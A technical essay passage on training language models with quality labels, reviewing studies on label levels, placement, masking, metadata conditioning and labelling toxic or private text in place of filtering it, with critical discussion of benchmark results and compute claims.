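Cui and colleagues mainly studied pretraining, but they also tested whether pairwise labels work better than rubric scores when fine-tuning a 7.5-billion-parameter language model on long questions and step-by-step answers. They expected rubric scores to bunch together because the collection was carefully selected, so they had the same judge compare documents in pairs as well. Each document was in seven comparisons, in random order, and a tie counted as half a win for each document. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model and cut its scores at the 10th, 30th, 60th and 85th percentiles to get five labels.

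| Training data | Average over 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No labels | 43.7 |
| Labels from rubric scores | 45.4 |
| Labels from pairwise comparisons | 46.1 |

The last step adds only 0.7 points, and Cui and colleagues report no error bars for it. Pairwise labels did better on seven benchmarks and worse on five. The largest gain, 3.4 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, accounts for nearly half of the difference in the average but amounts to only about one more problem solved out of 30. A second training run with a different random seed might well reverse the order of the two methods.

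The two methods also used different criteria. The pairwise judge had to verify the final answer and give credit for harder problems, while the rubric covered matters such as writing style and educational value. Better criteria could explain the whole gain. Pairwise judging also required the judge to read each document seven times instead of once, so it is worth first trying the better criteria in a rubric, which takes much less compute.

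### Noise in the ratings

Some of the variation in ratings reflects the rater rather than the item. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, measured this in about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They split each score into three parts: the quality on which reviewers agree, the reviewer's harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the submission. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Correcting for harshness or leniency therefore removes less than a tenth of the total variance, and about half of what remains is personal opinion.

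If half the variance in ratings is noise, the expected true quality of an item rated 2 standard deviations above the mean is only half that far above it. This assumes that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. Items with very high ratings tend to be good, but noise also tends to have raised their ratings, so items with the top label are on average less good than their raw scores suggest.

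More raters reduce the problem. With noise at this level, the best estimate of an item's distance from the mean is the average of its n independent ratings, measured from the mean, multiplied by n/(n + 1). One rating of +2 gives an estimate of +1, while nine ratings that average +1.5 give +1.35. Sorting by raw averages would put the first item ahead of the second, so a developer should make this correction before assigning labels.

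But the raters have to be independent. At NeurIPS, two committees separately reviewed the same 166 papers, and their average scores correlated at 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, which gives 0.50, but that is the correlation between two single reviewers. Averages of three independent reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. Perhaps the members of a committee influenced one another, in which case their scores contained less information than the same number of independent scores would.

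Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They found that review scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. If raters are better at spotting weak work than at ranking strong work, the boundary between the top two labels will be the least reliable.

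### What popularity measures

Citations are a popularity count, and such counts depend on age and subject. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, but on a growing site newer stories can have the advantage because they reach a larger audience. A competent story about a fashionable subject may get more votes than an excellent one about an obscure subject. Expert ratings can also be hard to compare across subjects, as the title of *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) indicates.

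A generative model can learn these confounds more easily than quality, because the subject of a text is usually obvious from its words. When asked for the top label, it may write about whatever was popular. A developer can reduce this risk by scoring each item against others of the same age and subject, so that the top label goes, for example, to the highest-rated tenth of the detective stories from March 2019. But this treats every group as equally good on average, which hides any real difference between them. Human comparisons of items from different groups can test that assumption, and a Bradley-Terry fit also needs them to put all the groups on one scale.

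## Writing the score into the training data

Once every item has a score, the developer has to decide how many levels to use, what form the label takes, where to put it, whether the model also learns to predict it, and which examples to leave unlabelled. Researchers have compared only a few of these options directly. Cui and colleagues, for example, tested a five-level label against a written critique, but did not compare critiques of different lengths or formats.

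### How many levels

Two levels are the simplest choice, and Korbak and colleagues used a "good" token and a "bad" one. Each label then has plenty of examples, but "good" covers everything from barely acceptable items to the best in the collection. If half the data has the top label, asking for that label can shift the output distribution by at most log 2 = 0.69 nats. If only a fifth has it, the limit rises to log 5 = 1.61 nats.

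With more levels, the boundaries between them start to matter. Suppose a reward model has scored 10,000 items from 0 to 10, and the scores follow a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the items sorted into five levels in three ways: by score ranges of equal width, by equal shares of the items, and by the percentiles that Cui and colleagues used for their pairwise scores.

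| Label | Equal ranges | Items | Equal shares | Items | Cui and colleagues' percentiles | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | below 2 | 0 | below 5.16 | 2,000 | below 4.72 | 1,000 |
| medium-low | 2 to 4 | 228 | 5.16 to 5.75 | 2,000 | 4.72 to 5.48 | 2,000 |
| medium | 4 to 6 | 4,772 | 5.75 to 6.25 | 2,000 | 5.48 to 6.25 | 3,000 |
| medium-high | 6 to 8 | 4,772 | 6.25 to 6.84 | 2,000 | 6.25 to 7.04 | 2,500 |
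| high | above 8 | 228 | above 6.84 | 2,000 | above 7.04 | 1,500 |

Equal ranges put 95 per cent of the items under two labels, leave the bottom label empty and give the top one 228 examples. Moving the top boundary up to 9 would leave it 13 or 14. Equal shares give every label the same number of examples, but an item less than one standard deviation above the mean can then get the top label. The average score under that label is 7.4, against 8.4 with equal ranges. If half the variance in the scores is noise, the average true quality is only 6.7 with equal shares and 7.2 with equal ranges, so equal ranges gain half a point but leave the top label with nearly nine-tenths fewer examples.

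*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses five equal shares and draws training examples evenly from them. A developer could also draw evenly from the equal ranges, but each item in the top range would then appear 21 times as often as one in the middle, and a network might memorise it. Quark trains a language model on its own outputs and sorts the whole pool again after each round of generation. An early output may fall from the top fifth to the middle as better ones arrive, but this does no harm because every item is relabelled before training resumes. If relabelling everything is impractical, fixed thresholds are safer, as long as new scores are on the same scale as the old ones.

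### Tokens, words, numbers and lists

Each quality level can have its own new special token, which takes up one position in the text and can't appear by accident in ordinary writing. But the token's vector has no meaning at first, so the model has to learn it entirely from the labelled examples. Lu and colleagues use this method, with one learned vector for each bin of scores.

Cui and colleagues instead wrote their levels as ordinary text, from "[low]" to "[high]", which left the model's vocabulary unchanged. Training on a lot of English text also gives a model some information about the order of the levels, such as "high" being above "medium-high". But familiar words can bring unwanted associations. Many web pages have "5 stars" above a product review, and a model trained on them may continue "5 stars:" with praise for a product. Brackets and a fixed wording make the label more distinctive.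 The label should also be short enough for users to type. The image model Pony Diffusion V6 was trained with long cumulative labels, and users had to enter the whole string to get the full effect.

Writing scores as digits allows many levels without adding new tokens to the vocabulary. Depending on how the model splits text into tokens, "47" may be a single token with no built-in connection to "46", or a "4" followed by a "7". Either way, the model has to learn from the data that 47 is slightly better than 46.

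A score embedding builds this order in. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, a post introducing software for the purpose, describes a learned linear function that converts the score s into a vector of the same size as a token's:

v(s) = s·w + b

For a model whose token vectors have 1,024 entries, w and b are two lists of 1,024 numbers that training adjusts along with everything else. The vector for a score of 0.5 is halfway between those for 0 and 1, so nearby scores start out with similar vectors. This method loses no information to binning, but the post says that nobody may yet have shown that it makes training more efficient. The post also calls discrete tokens easier, because the extra vector shifts the positions of all the tokens and the software has to adjust for that. A user could ask for a score of 2 even if the training scores only went up to 1, because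 the formula gives a vector for any number, but no training example shows what text should follow that vector.

Written critiques can explain why an item is good or bad, and they did better than five-level labels in one comparison by Cui and colleagues. They make generation more work, because someone has to write a critique of the output before the model produces it. A critique that mentions a document's subject also reveals some of the document's content, so the model may use the critique as a summary and learn less about quality from it.

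Branwen's sorted lists do without scores altogether. Each training record contains several options, numbered from best to worst. A record modelled on his example about a frog might be:

```
1. The frog waited for the heron to blink, and was gone.
2. The frog jumped into the pond with a splash.
3. The frog was green and it was a frog.
```

After a model has trained on many lists that always put the best option first, "1." works as a label for top quality. The user types "1." and stops the model before it writes "2." During training, the model also sees good and bad versions side by side, which makes differences in quality easier to separate from differences in subject.

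The same model can rank new options. A program computes the model's probability for the list in each possible order, and the most probable order is the ranking. Three options have only 6 orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so comparing two options at a time is more practical for longer lists. Because first place means more in a longer list, all the lists should have the same length or begin with their length. The whole list also has to fit in the model's context window, so the method suits sentences and short poems better than novels.

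### Where the label goes

A label can influence only the text that follows it, so most developers put it at the front. If a long document doesn't fit into one training sequence, each piece needs its own copy of the label. Korbak and colleagues label every sentence or line separately, which is useful when a fault affects only part of a document.

When fine-tuning on conversations, Cui and colleagues put the label in the system message, the instructions that come before the user's first question. One label then covers the whole conversation, even if its answers vary in quality. A developer who has scores for individual answers can avoid this by making each answer a separate record, with the earlier conversation as its prompt.

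A label can also go after the text. It then has no effect on how the model writes, but learning to predict it might teach the model to notice what makes a document good. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared the two positions. They trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. An automatic rater had scored each page for educational value, and the collection included only pages that scored 3 or more after rounding. The coarse label was the rounded score of 3, 4 or 5. The fine label was ten times the unrounded score, a whole number from 25 to 50. These are the average results on nine benchmarks:

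| Position of the score | Coarse label | Fine label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the text | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| After the text | 47.1 | 46.8 |

A model trained without labels averaged 46.7, and one trained with the page's web address before the text averaged 47.7. A model trained with the fine score before the text matched the unlabelled model's final result after 60 billion tokens. With the coarse score after the text, this took 80 billion tokens.

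Fan and colleagues conclude that labels before the text need to be fine-grained. They suspect that predicting a fine score after the text takes up too much of the model's capacity, and they found that a document's topic was harder to identify from such a model's internal state. But the benchmark evidence that coarse labels work better after the text is weak. The coarse label's lead comes entirely from one test, of reasoning about social situations, and the fine label is very slightly ahead on the other eight. Fan and colleagues also averaged three training runs only for the versions that beat the unlabelled model.

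The experiment measures whether labels help a model learn, not whether asking for a high score improves its output. Fan and colleagues left the label empty when they tested the models trained with labels in front. Cui and colleagues also found that, when given no label, a model trained with coarse labels did about as well as an ordinary one, but it did much better when given a label. The coarse label's poor result in the table is therefore no reason to avoid five levels if users will ask for the top one.

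### Training the model to predict the label

A developer can mask the label, so that the model receives it as input but isn't trained to predict it. This happens automatically in image diffusion models because, as *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion* (2024) points out, their loss applies only to the image and not to the information that comes with it.

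Developers can train a language model to predict the labels as well as the text, or they can mask the labels, which excludes them from the training loss. Fan and colleagues mask labels that come before the text. Cui and colleagues mask them in fine-tuning but not in pretraining. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes using both approaches in turn. Each training example began with a readable description of its content type, language, domain and source. The model learned to predict this description for about 3.8 trillion tokens, after which the developers masked it so that training would concentrate on the text itself. They hypothesised that the model had by then learned to use the description.

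Predicting a label at the start of a document teaches a model little, because the only information it can use is how common each label is. Without a prompt, such a model may also generate a label first, at random and in about the same proportions as in the data, and then text to match it.

Even with masking, the model can rate existing text. A program computes the text's probability after each label and applies Bayes' rule:

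p(label | x) = p(label) · p(x | label) / Σ p(c) · p(x | c)

where the sum runs over all the labels c. Suppose a fifth of the data is labelled "high" and the rest "low". If a text has a log-probability of −1,000 after "high" and −1,003 after "low", it is about 20 times as likely after "high". The odds of "high" rise from 1 to 4 to about 5 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent. This takes one pass over the text for each label. It is also delicate, because an error of 3 parts in 1,000 in one of the log-probabilities would wipe out the difference.

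Putting the label after the text is a more direct way to get ratings. Fan and colleagues had their model predict the two-digit score at the end of documents and found its predictions highly accurate. The developer can use such a model to score new documents, although it will reproduce the original rater's mistakes. If the same score appeared at both ends of a record, the model could copy the first one instead of learning to rate the text.

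### Leaving the label off

If every training example has a label, the model is never trained on text without one, and a user who leaves the label out may get odd results. The usual remedy is to omit the label from a random share of the examples. Fan and colleagues omit it 10 per cent of the time. If the program picks a new random share on each pass through the data, no example permanently loses its label, which matters when the top label has only 228 examples.

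Labels have to be omitted independently of quality. If a developer scores only the documents that look promising, the model will learn to associate a missing label with poor text. Cui and colleagues labelled only the mathematics and code in one of their collections, about 15 per cent of it, and did almost exactly as well on average as when they labelled everything. In that collection, however, having a label also indicated that a document was mathematics or code.

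Examples without labels also make guidance possible, because guidance usually exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without a condition. *Don't drop your samples!* describes an alternative for image models, in which the model receives both a caption and a score for how well the caption fits the picture. The model learns to rely little on the caption when the score is low, so guidance can compare predictions made with high and low scores, and training never has to omit the caption. A developer with quality labels can likewise compare predictions for "high" and "low" if both labels have enough examples.

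### Source, rater and other fields

A quality label can easily become a proxy for the source of the text. Suppose a collection has 5,000 encyclopaedia articles, 60 per cent of them labelled "high", and 5,000 forum posts, 10 per cent of them labelled "high". Encyclopaedia articles then make up 86 per cent of the 3,500 items labelled "high", so asking for "high" mostly produces encyclopaedia prose. If each record also names its source, a user can ask for "forum, high" and get text like the 500 forum posts with that label. The source label captures the difference between the two kinds of text, so the quality label can capture differences within each kind.

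Branwen also suggests recording the dataset and the rater, either as a plain list separated by vertical bars or as named fields. If the rater is recorded, a model can learn that "high" from a harsh rater means more than "high" from a generous one. This weakens privacy, because anyone who has the model could ask for text that a particular person would like. Replacing names with random numbers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because someone might recognise a person from their tastes.

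When Fan and colleagues put both the web address and the fine score in front of each document, the model learned faster at first but finished no better than one trained without either. They weren't testing whether including the source keeps the score from acting as a substitute for the source, so the result is a reason to expect less from extra fields, but not to leave them out. The program should omit each field independently, so that a user can later ask for high quality without naming a source or a rater.

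A record for a language model could then have the form below. The first line is the label, which the developer may mask, and the second is the text:

```
source: village archive | rater: 17 | quality: high
The ice went out on Tuesday, and the geese ...
```

For an image model, the label can go at the front of the caption. The record can keep the original score as well, so that the developer can change the boundaries later or switch to a score embedding:

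```
image:   heron_0412.png
caption: quality high, photograph, a grey heron in shallow water
score:   7.9
```

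## Pretraining a language model with quality labels

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token from billions or trillions of tokens of general text. People have rated almost none of that text, so quality labels usually have to come from a judge model. Cui and colleagues at NVIDIA tried this with models of 7.5 and 12 billion parameters.

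The judge model applies its five-criterion rubric to every document once, before training starts, and summarizes its assessment in a critique of one or two sentences. A program then puts either the five-level label or the critique in front of the document, and training uses the ordinary next-token loss. During testing, a label or critique goes in front of every question.

### What the labels gained

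In one experiment, a 7.5-billion-parameter model was trained from scratch on Dolmino, a public mixture of about 106 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics, code and other text. Only two collections in the mixture, one of mathematics and one of code, had quality labels. A second model was trained on the same mixture without labels.

| Test | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
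| MATH (competition problems) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| Four tests of knowledge and reading | 45.9 | 47.3 |
| Average of all eight | 43.1 | 48.7 |

Mathematics and code account for nearly nine-tenths of the gain in the average. The table has no error bars, and GSM8K scores seem to vary a lot between runs. Another unlabelled model, trained on the same mixture after 95 billion tokens of earlier pretraining, scored only 29.7 on GSM8K despite nearly twice as much training. Chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 14 points, but it could easily explain a gain of 3 or 4 on this test.

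That second starting point also allowed a comparison between labelling everything and labelling only the mathematics and code:

| Documents with labels | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Average of eight | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| All | 68.5 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 53.2 | 51.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 53.1 | 54.7 |

Labelling everything matches partial labelling on average only because of its very high GSM8K score. Dolmino contains the practice problems that come with GSM8K, and Cui and colleagues think that labelling them helped the model on the test. Without GSM8K, labelling everything gains less than 2 points and partial labelling gains more than 5. They suggest that the judge's scores are less reliable for ordinary web pages. In partial labelling, the labelled part is 15 per cent of the collection, but it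 made up about 22 per cent of the training tokens because the team repeated some of it.

### One model, six ways to ask

The next table shows how the model trained with labels on mathematics and code performed with each label in front of the question and with no label.

| Label | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
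| low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| high | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

Without a label at test time, the model has the same average score as one trained without labels, so the whole gain depends on supplying one. The label lets the user request more careful solutions, which the model otherwise mixes with careless ones.

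The GSM8K column is good evidence that the model learned what the labels mean, because the score rises at every step from "low" to "high". On MBPP, however, every label adds between 7 and 10 points, and "low" does as well as any other. Since only mathematics and code had labels, the presence of a label, regardless of its value, could explain the MBPP gain.

The MBPP scores also depend on a change to the test. Under the original scoring, the "[high]" label lowered the score from 49.6 to 21.8, mainly because the model gave its functions more descriptive names than the test required. It used the wrong name in 58 per cent of its answers, compared with 4 per cent without a label. The team therefore added the first line of each function to the question, which specifies the name. The change is reasonable, since a function's name has little to do with whether the program works, but the team made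 it after seeing the low score.

Using a high label can also produce the wrong kind of output. When the team trained the model further on a collection of code alone, it scored 44.8 on HumanEval with the label "[medium-low]" but only 36.0 with "[high]", about the same as the unlabelled model's 35.6. Only 3.5 per cent of that collection had the top label. On MBPP, using "[high]" produced longer programs, which more often failed because they relied on libraries that the test system didn't have.

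### How the team picked the prefix

Cui and colleagues report the best of the six results in the table. For the general mixture, they use the single label with the highest average, "medium-high". For the models trained further on mathematics or code alone, they pick the best label separately for each test.

The search for critiques was wider. A coding agent looked through the critiques in the training data and drew up 27 for mathematics and 23 for code, ranging from high praise to "Poor quality content." The team tried all 50 on the benchmarks they report and kept the best one. They don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose it.

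Choosing a prefix this way inflates its score. If 50 prefixes were equally good and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would be about 2.2 points above the average. With six prefixes, it would be about 1.3 points above.

The team gave the unlabelled model the same search, which removes some of the bias. But the scores of a model trained to respond to prefixes are likely to vary more from one prefix to the next, so the search is likely to help that model more. The search also helped the unlabelled model, even though it had never trained on critiques. The best critique prefix raised its average from 46.8 to 49.6 and its MATH score from 39.6 to 48.7.

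| Training | Best label or no prefix | Best critique or no prefix |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| Labels | 53.1 | – |
| Critiques | – | 55.7 |

Labels improve on the unlabelled model's better score of 49.6 by 3.5 points, and critiques improve on it by 6.1. The gain from labels doesn't depend entirely on the search, because a user who just asked for "high" would get 51.7. The results don't allow the same check for critiques because they include only the winning prefix.

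The advantage of critiques over labels in these averages is also inconsistent across tests and training data. On the general mixture, critiques scored 18 points higher than labels on GSM8K but 5 points lower on MATH. When the team trained on mathematics or code alone, the best labels beat the best critiques on three of four tests, including by 13 points on MBPP.

### Later in training

Quality labels might help a half-trained model but not a nearly finished one. To test this, the team took a 12-billion-parameter model at two points in a much longer pretraining run, after 12 trillion and 18 trillion tokens. From each point, they trained it further on up to about 34 billion tokens of mathematics or code, with and without labels.

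| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| + training without labels | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| + training with labels | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| + training without labels | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| + training with labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

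At 12 trillion tokens, the labels help on all four tests. At 18 trillion, the extra mathematics training does harm with or without them. GSM8K falls from 92.1 to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them, and MATH falls by 8 points even with labels. Labels reduced the damage, but the model would have been better at mathematics without the extra training. The results for code are mixed. Compared with unlabelled training, labels raise the HumanEval score by 10 points but lower the MBPP score by nearly 5.

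The gains shrink again in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from a smaller set of questions and answers. On three such sets, rubric labels raised the average by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the fact that these sets were already selected for quality, which leaves fewer differences to label.

They also asked whether discarding the weaker documents would work as well. They trained models on the top one, two or three levels of the mathematics collection, and those trained on more levels did better. The model trained on only the top level eventually got worse, probably from repeating too few documents too often. But all three sets kept their labels, so this experiment shows the effect of discarding data and doesn't compare labels with ordinary filtering.

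### The claim of 2.8 times less compute

Cui and colleagues estimate that their method, even with the judge's computation included, reaches a given score with up to 2.8 times less computation than ordinary training. They count 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token that the judge processes or generates.

Labelling can take a small share of the total compute. The judge has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, so processing a token takes 6 billion operations. Training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on that token takes 45 billion. If the judge generates as many tokens as it processes, labelling all the data adds about 27 per cent to the compute for one training pass. Labelling 15 per cent of the data adds about 4 per cent. The labels can then be reused for later passes and other models.

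The factor of 2.8 is the best result from the models trained further on mathematics or code. On the general mixture, the saving on programming tests was a factor of 1.8 to 3.1. In mathematics, the unlabelled model never matched the labelled one, so the saving could not be calculated. On tests of knowledge and reading, the two models scored about the same after a quarter of the mixture, and the labelled model was only 1.5 points ahead at the end.

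Such ratios are also sensitive to how the team chose the prefix. Scores rise slowly late in training, so a 2-point advantage from a lucky prefix can look like a large saving in computation. Users also get the saving only if they supply a label.

### Why labels might speed up learning

In some experiments, training with labels helps a model even when it gets no label at test time. Fan and colleagues saw this effect when they put fine-grained scores before the text, but not when they used a coarse label. NVIDIA's five-level labels didn't have this effect either.

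The clearest evidence comes from labels that give a document's source rather than its quality. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as "en.wikipedia.org", in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of training. They used plain text for the rest so that the model would also work without a name. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, against 55.7 for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, which is the basis for their claim of 33 per cent less data. Each figure comes from one training run, but the method also helped at three other model sizes and on two other collections of training text.

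The final stretch of training on plain text helps the model work without labels. A model that saw website names on every document to the end of training averaged only 50.3 when tested without one. The NVIDIA results show some of the same effect. When every document in the extra training on code had a label, the model scored 40.1 on MBPP when tested without one, nearly 10 points below the model trained without labels.

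Gao and colleagues then replaced each website name with a random string, the same one for every page of that site. The average was again 56.7. A random string doesn't describe a site, so the benefit must come from marking which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions from a language model averaged 56.6.

They offer two tentative explanations. The model may learn which groups of documents are useful and learn more from those, or it may represent the collection in a more organised way without distinguishing good groups from bad ones. If the first is right, quality labels should be a particularly good way to group documents, because they provide information the model would otherwise have to infer. A result from Fan and colleagues complicates both explanations. They put the same five meaningless tokens in front of most documents, and the average still rose from 46.7 to 47.1, even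 though the tokens did not distinguish one document from another.

Gao and colleagues also chose their test-time prefixes fairly. They invented a suitable web address for each benchmark, such as "www.factquizmaster.com" for a test of science questions, and deliberately avoided trial and error. The prefixes raised their model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, and the ordinary model's by only 0.1. The half-point gain is much smaller than the one the NVIDIA team found, but Gao and colleagues used a different kind of label and a smaller model.

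### When labels do harm

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied labels on artificial data, where the exact meaning of each label was known. A program generated strings of symbols by applying grammar rules at five levels. At each level it picked one of two sets of rules at random, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The label showed which set it had picked at none, one, three or all five levels. Half of the training strings carried the label and half had blanks in its place.

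The researchers then gave each model the start of a string, without a label, and measured how often it completed the string grammatically:

| Levels in the label | 5 symbols given | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels fail almost completely. With 25 or more, partial labels give a modest gain, and the most detailed label gives none.

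Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction in two. Let x be the prompt, y the continuation and j the label. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) · p(j | x)

where the sum runs over all possible labels. A model that receives the label in training gets good at the first factor, continuing a text whose type it knows. It gets less practice at the second, which is working out the type from the prompt. A long prompt makes the type obvious, so the weakness only shows with short ones. In support, they found that after five symbols the internal states of the models with detailed labels revealed almost nothing about the grammar, while those of the unlabelled model did.

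This account doesn't fit all of the data. A model that can't identify the grammar should also be worse at predicting the next symbol, yet the prediction losses of all four models after five symbols differed by at most 0.0001. Something about generating a whole string must produce a difference that doesn't appear in the average loss.

Supplying the label at test time brought the prediction loss well below that of the unlabelled model. This is a reason to put a quality label in front of every request, which also avoids the problem with short prompts. If users won't add the label, a developer can keep it simple and finish training on plain text.

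### Richer signals

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model on text labelled with a vocabulary of 844 descriptive features, which they obtained from the internal activity of an existing language model. They give each short segment of text its own selection of features, whereas a five-level label describes a whole document with one word. A feature can be marked as present or absent, so a user can steer away from it as well as towards it.

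Text that follows a label can weaken the label's effect. If the training data mixes Wikipedia with the discussion site Reddit, a few chatty sentences in the prompt may lead a model to continue as if the text came from Reddit, and a careless prompt could override a quality label in the same way. Castillo and colleagues therefore send the features through a separate network, which the main model can read from but the text cannot alter. They report stronger steering than prompting achieves on comparable models, and much better resistance to prompts designed to undo it. They steered by content and behaviour rather than quality, so this is only indirect evidence about quality scores.

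Two other parts of their method address problems that also arise with quality labels. They splice together segments of different documents so that the preceding text is less useful for predicting what comes next and the model relies more on the features. They also train the model to predict the features of the next segment, so it can generate them itself and continue when a user supplies none.

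## Labelling undesirable text instead of removing it

Text collected from the web contains insults, private addresses and sloppy code as well as dull writing. A developer who doesn't want a model to produce such text can remove it from the training data, or label it and never prompt the finished model with that label. By the Bayes calculation given earlier, the two methods should produce much the same output. But a model trained with labels can still write the undesirable text because it has learned from all of it, whereas removal leaves little of it to learn from.

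### The founding comparison

Korbak and colleagues compared the two methods in 2023, along with three others and plain imitation. They pretrained small models, with 124 million parameters each, on 3.32 billion tokens. There were three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

- Toxicity: a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.
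- Personal information: a program counted items such as names, addresses and phone numbers per character of text.
- Code style: a checker counted violations of PEP 8, the style guide for Python, per character of code.

For conditional training, they set a strict threshold for labelling a sentence or line of code with the "good" token rather than the "bad" one. In the first task, its toxicity probability had to be below about 0.0006. In the second and third, the scorer had to detect no faults. They left the token off a random 1 per cent of sentences, which made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

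The table shows what each method maximises for a sentence x that follows the text h. R(x) is the sentence's score, which is higher for better text, and π is the model. The letter w stands for each token of the sentence in turn, and g for everything before that token. The developer chooses the threshold t and the weights α and β.

| Method | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | log π(x \| h) |
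| Filtering | log π(x \| h) if the document's average R is above t, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional training | log π(c, x \| h), where c is "good" if R(x) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise |
| Unlikelihood | log π(x \| h) if R(x) > t, otherwise α Σ log(1 − π(w \| g)) |
| Reward-weighted regression | exp(R(x)/β) · log π(x \| h) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | α Σ exp((R(x) − V)/β) · log π(w \| g) − (1 − α) Σ (V − R(x))² |

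Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a bad sentence. Unlike reward-weighted regression, advantage-weighted regression gives more weight to sentences that score higher than the model's own estimates, which it makes at each token.

Korbak and colleagues started with the "good" token when generating text. The model had learned to predict the labels, so after one good sentence it could have produced a "bad" token followed by a bad sentence. They prevented this by setting the "bad" token's probability to zero.

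On the toxicity task, the average score of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 with plain imitation and 0.0011 with labels, a thirteenfold reduction. The score with labels was still falling when training ended. However, the same classifier labelled the data and scored the output, so the model may have learned some of the classifier's errors along with its standard for what counts as toxic.

Filtering came first or second at reducing faults in all three tasks, and it beat labels on code style. But in the tasks on personal information and code style, it also reduced capability more than any other method. Korbak and colleagues measured capability by how far a model's predictions were from those of a much larger model. Labels reduced capability less, and models trained with them did slightly better than models trained by plain imitation at predicting the last word of a passage. However, when the models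 had to write working programs, filtering did as well as labels or better.

The other three methods were less reliable. The two forms of weighted regression reduced faults only a little, and unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but not on the other two tasks.

### Adversarial prompts and late labels

Samples generated without a prompt show what a model tends to write when nobody is trying to provoke it, so Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts meant to elicit bad output. It did this over ten rounds, building on the most successful earlier prompts. Models trained with labels or filtering generally resisted these prompts best, although unlikelihood training did better than either on toxicity. On toxicity and personal information, the labelled model scored up to ten times lower than one trained by plain imitation. But all the models' scores were still rising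 by the tenth round, so a more persistent search would probably have found worse output.

They also tested whether they could start using the labels late in training. In one run they switched the plain model to labelled text halfway through training, and in another they switched after nine-tenths.

| When the labels began | Items of personal information per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1.3 |
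| Halfway | 1.8 |
| For the last tenth | 2.3 |

The model trained with labels only late in training was also easier to prompt into producing undesirable text. After one round of adversarial prompts, it had a score that the model trained with labels from the start reached only after ten rounds.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that teaching good behaviour from the start is better than teaching bad behaviour and then trying to undo it. The experiment supports this only in part, because a model given labels later also trains on fewer of them. Adding two new tokens to a trained model also disrupted it for about the first 100 million tokens of further training, nearly a third of the shorter run. A developer who has to add labels late might therefore do better to use ordinary words as labels, since these were already in the model's training data.

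### Removing words instead of documents

The comparison also put filtering at a disadvantage, because the filter applied to whole documents and the labels to single sentences. A finer filter might have had smaller drawbacks.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested much finer filters. They tried to keep a model from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, while preserving its knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in educational web pages. One version left those tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. The other also replaced them with a placeholder.

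In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens harmed ability in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. This advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the medical tokens left the model as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less computation, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. Token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

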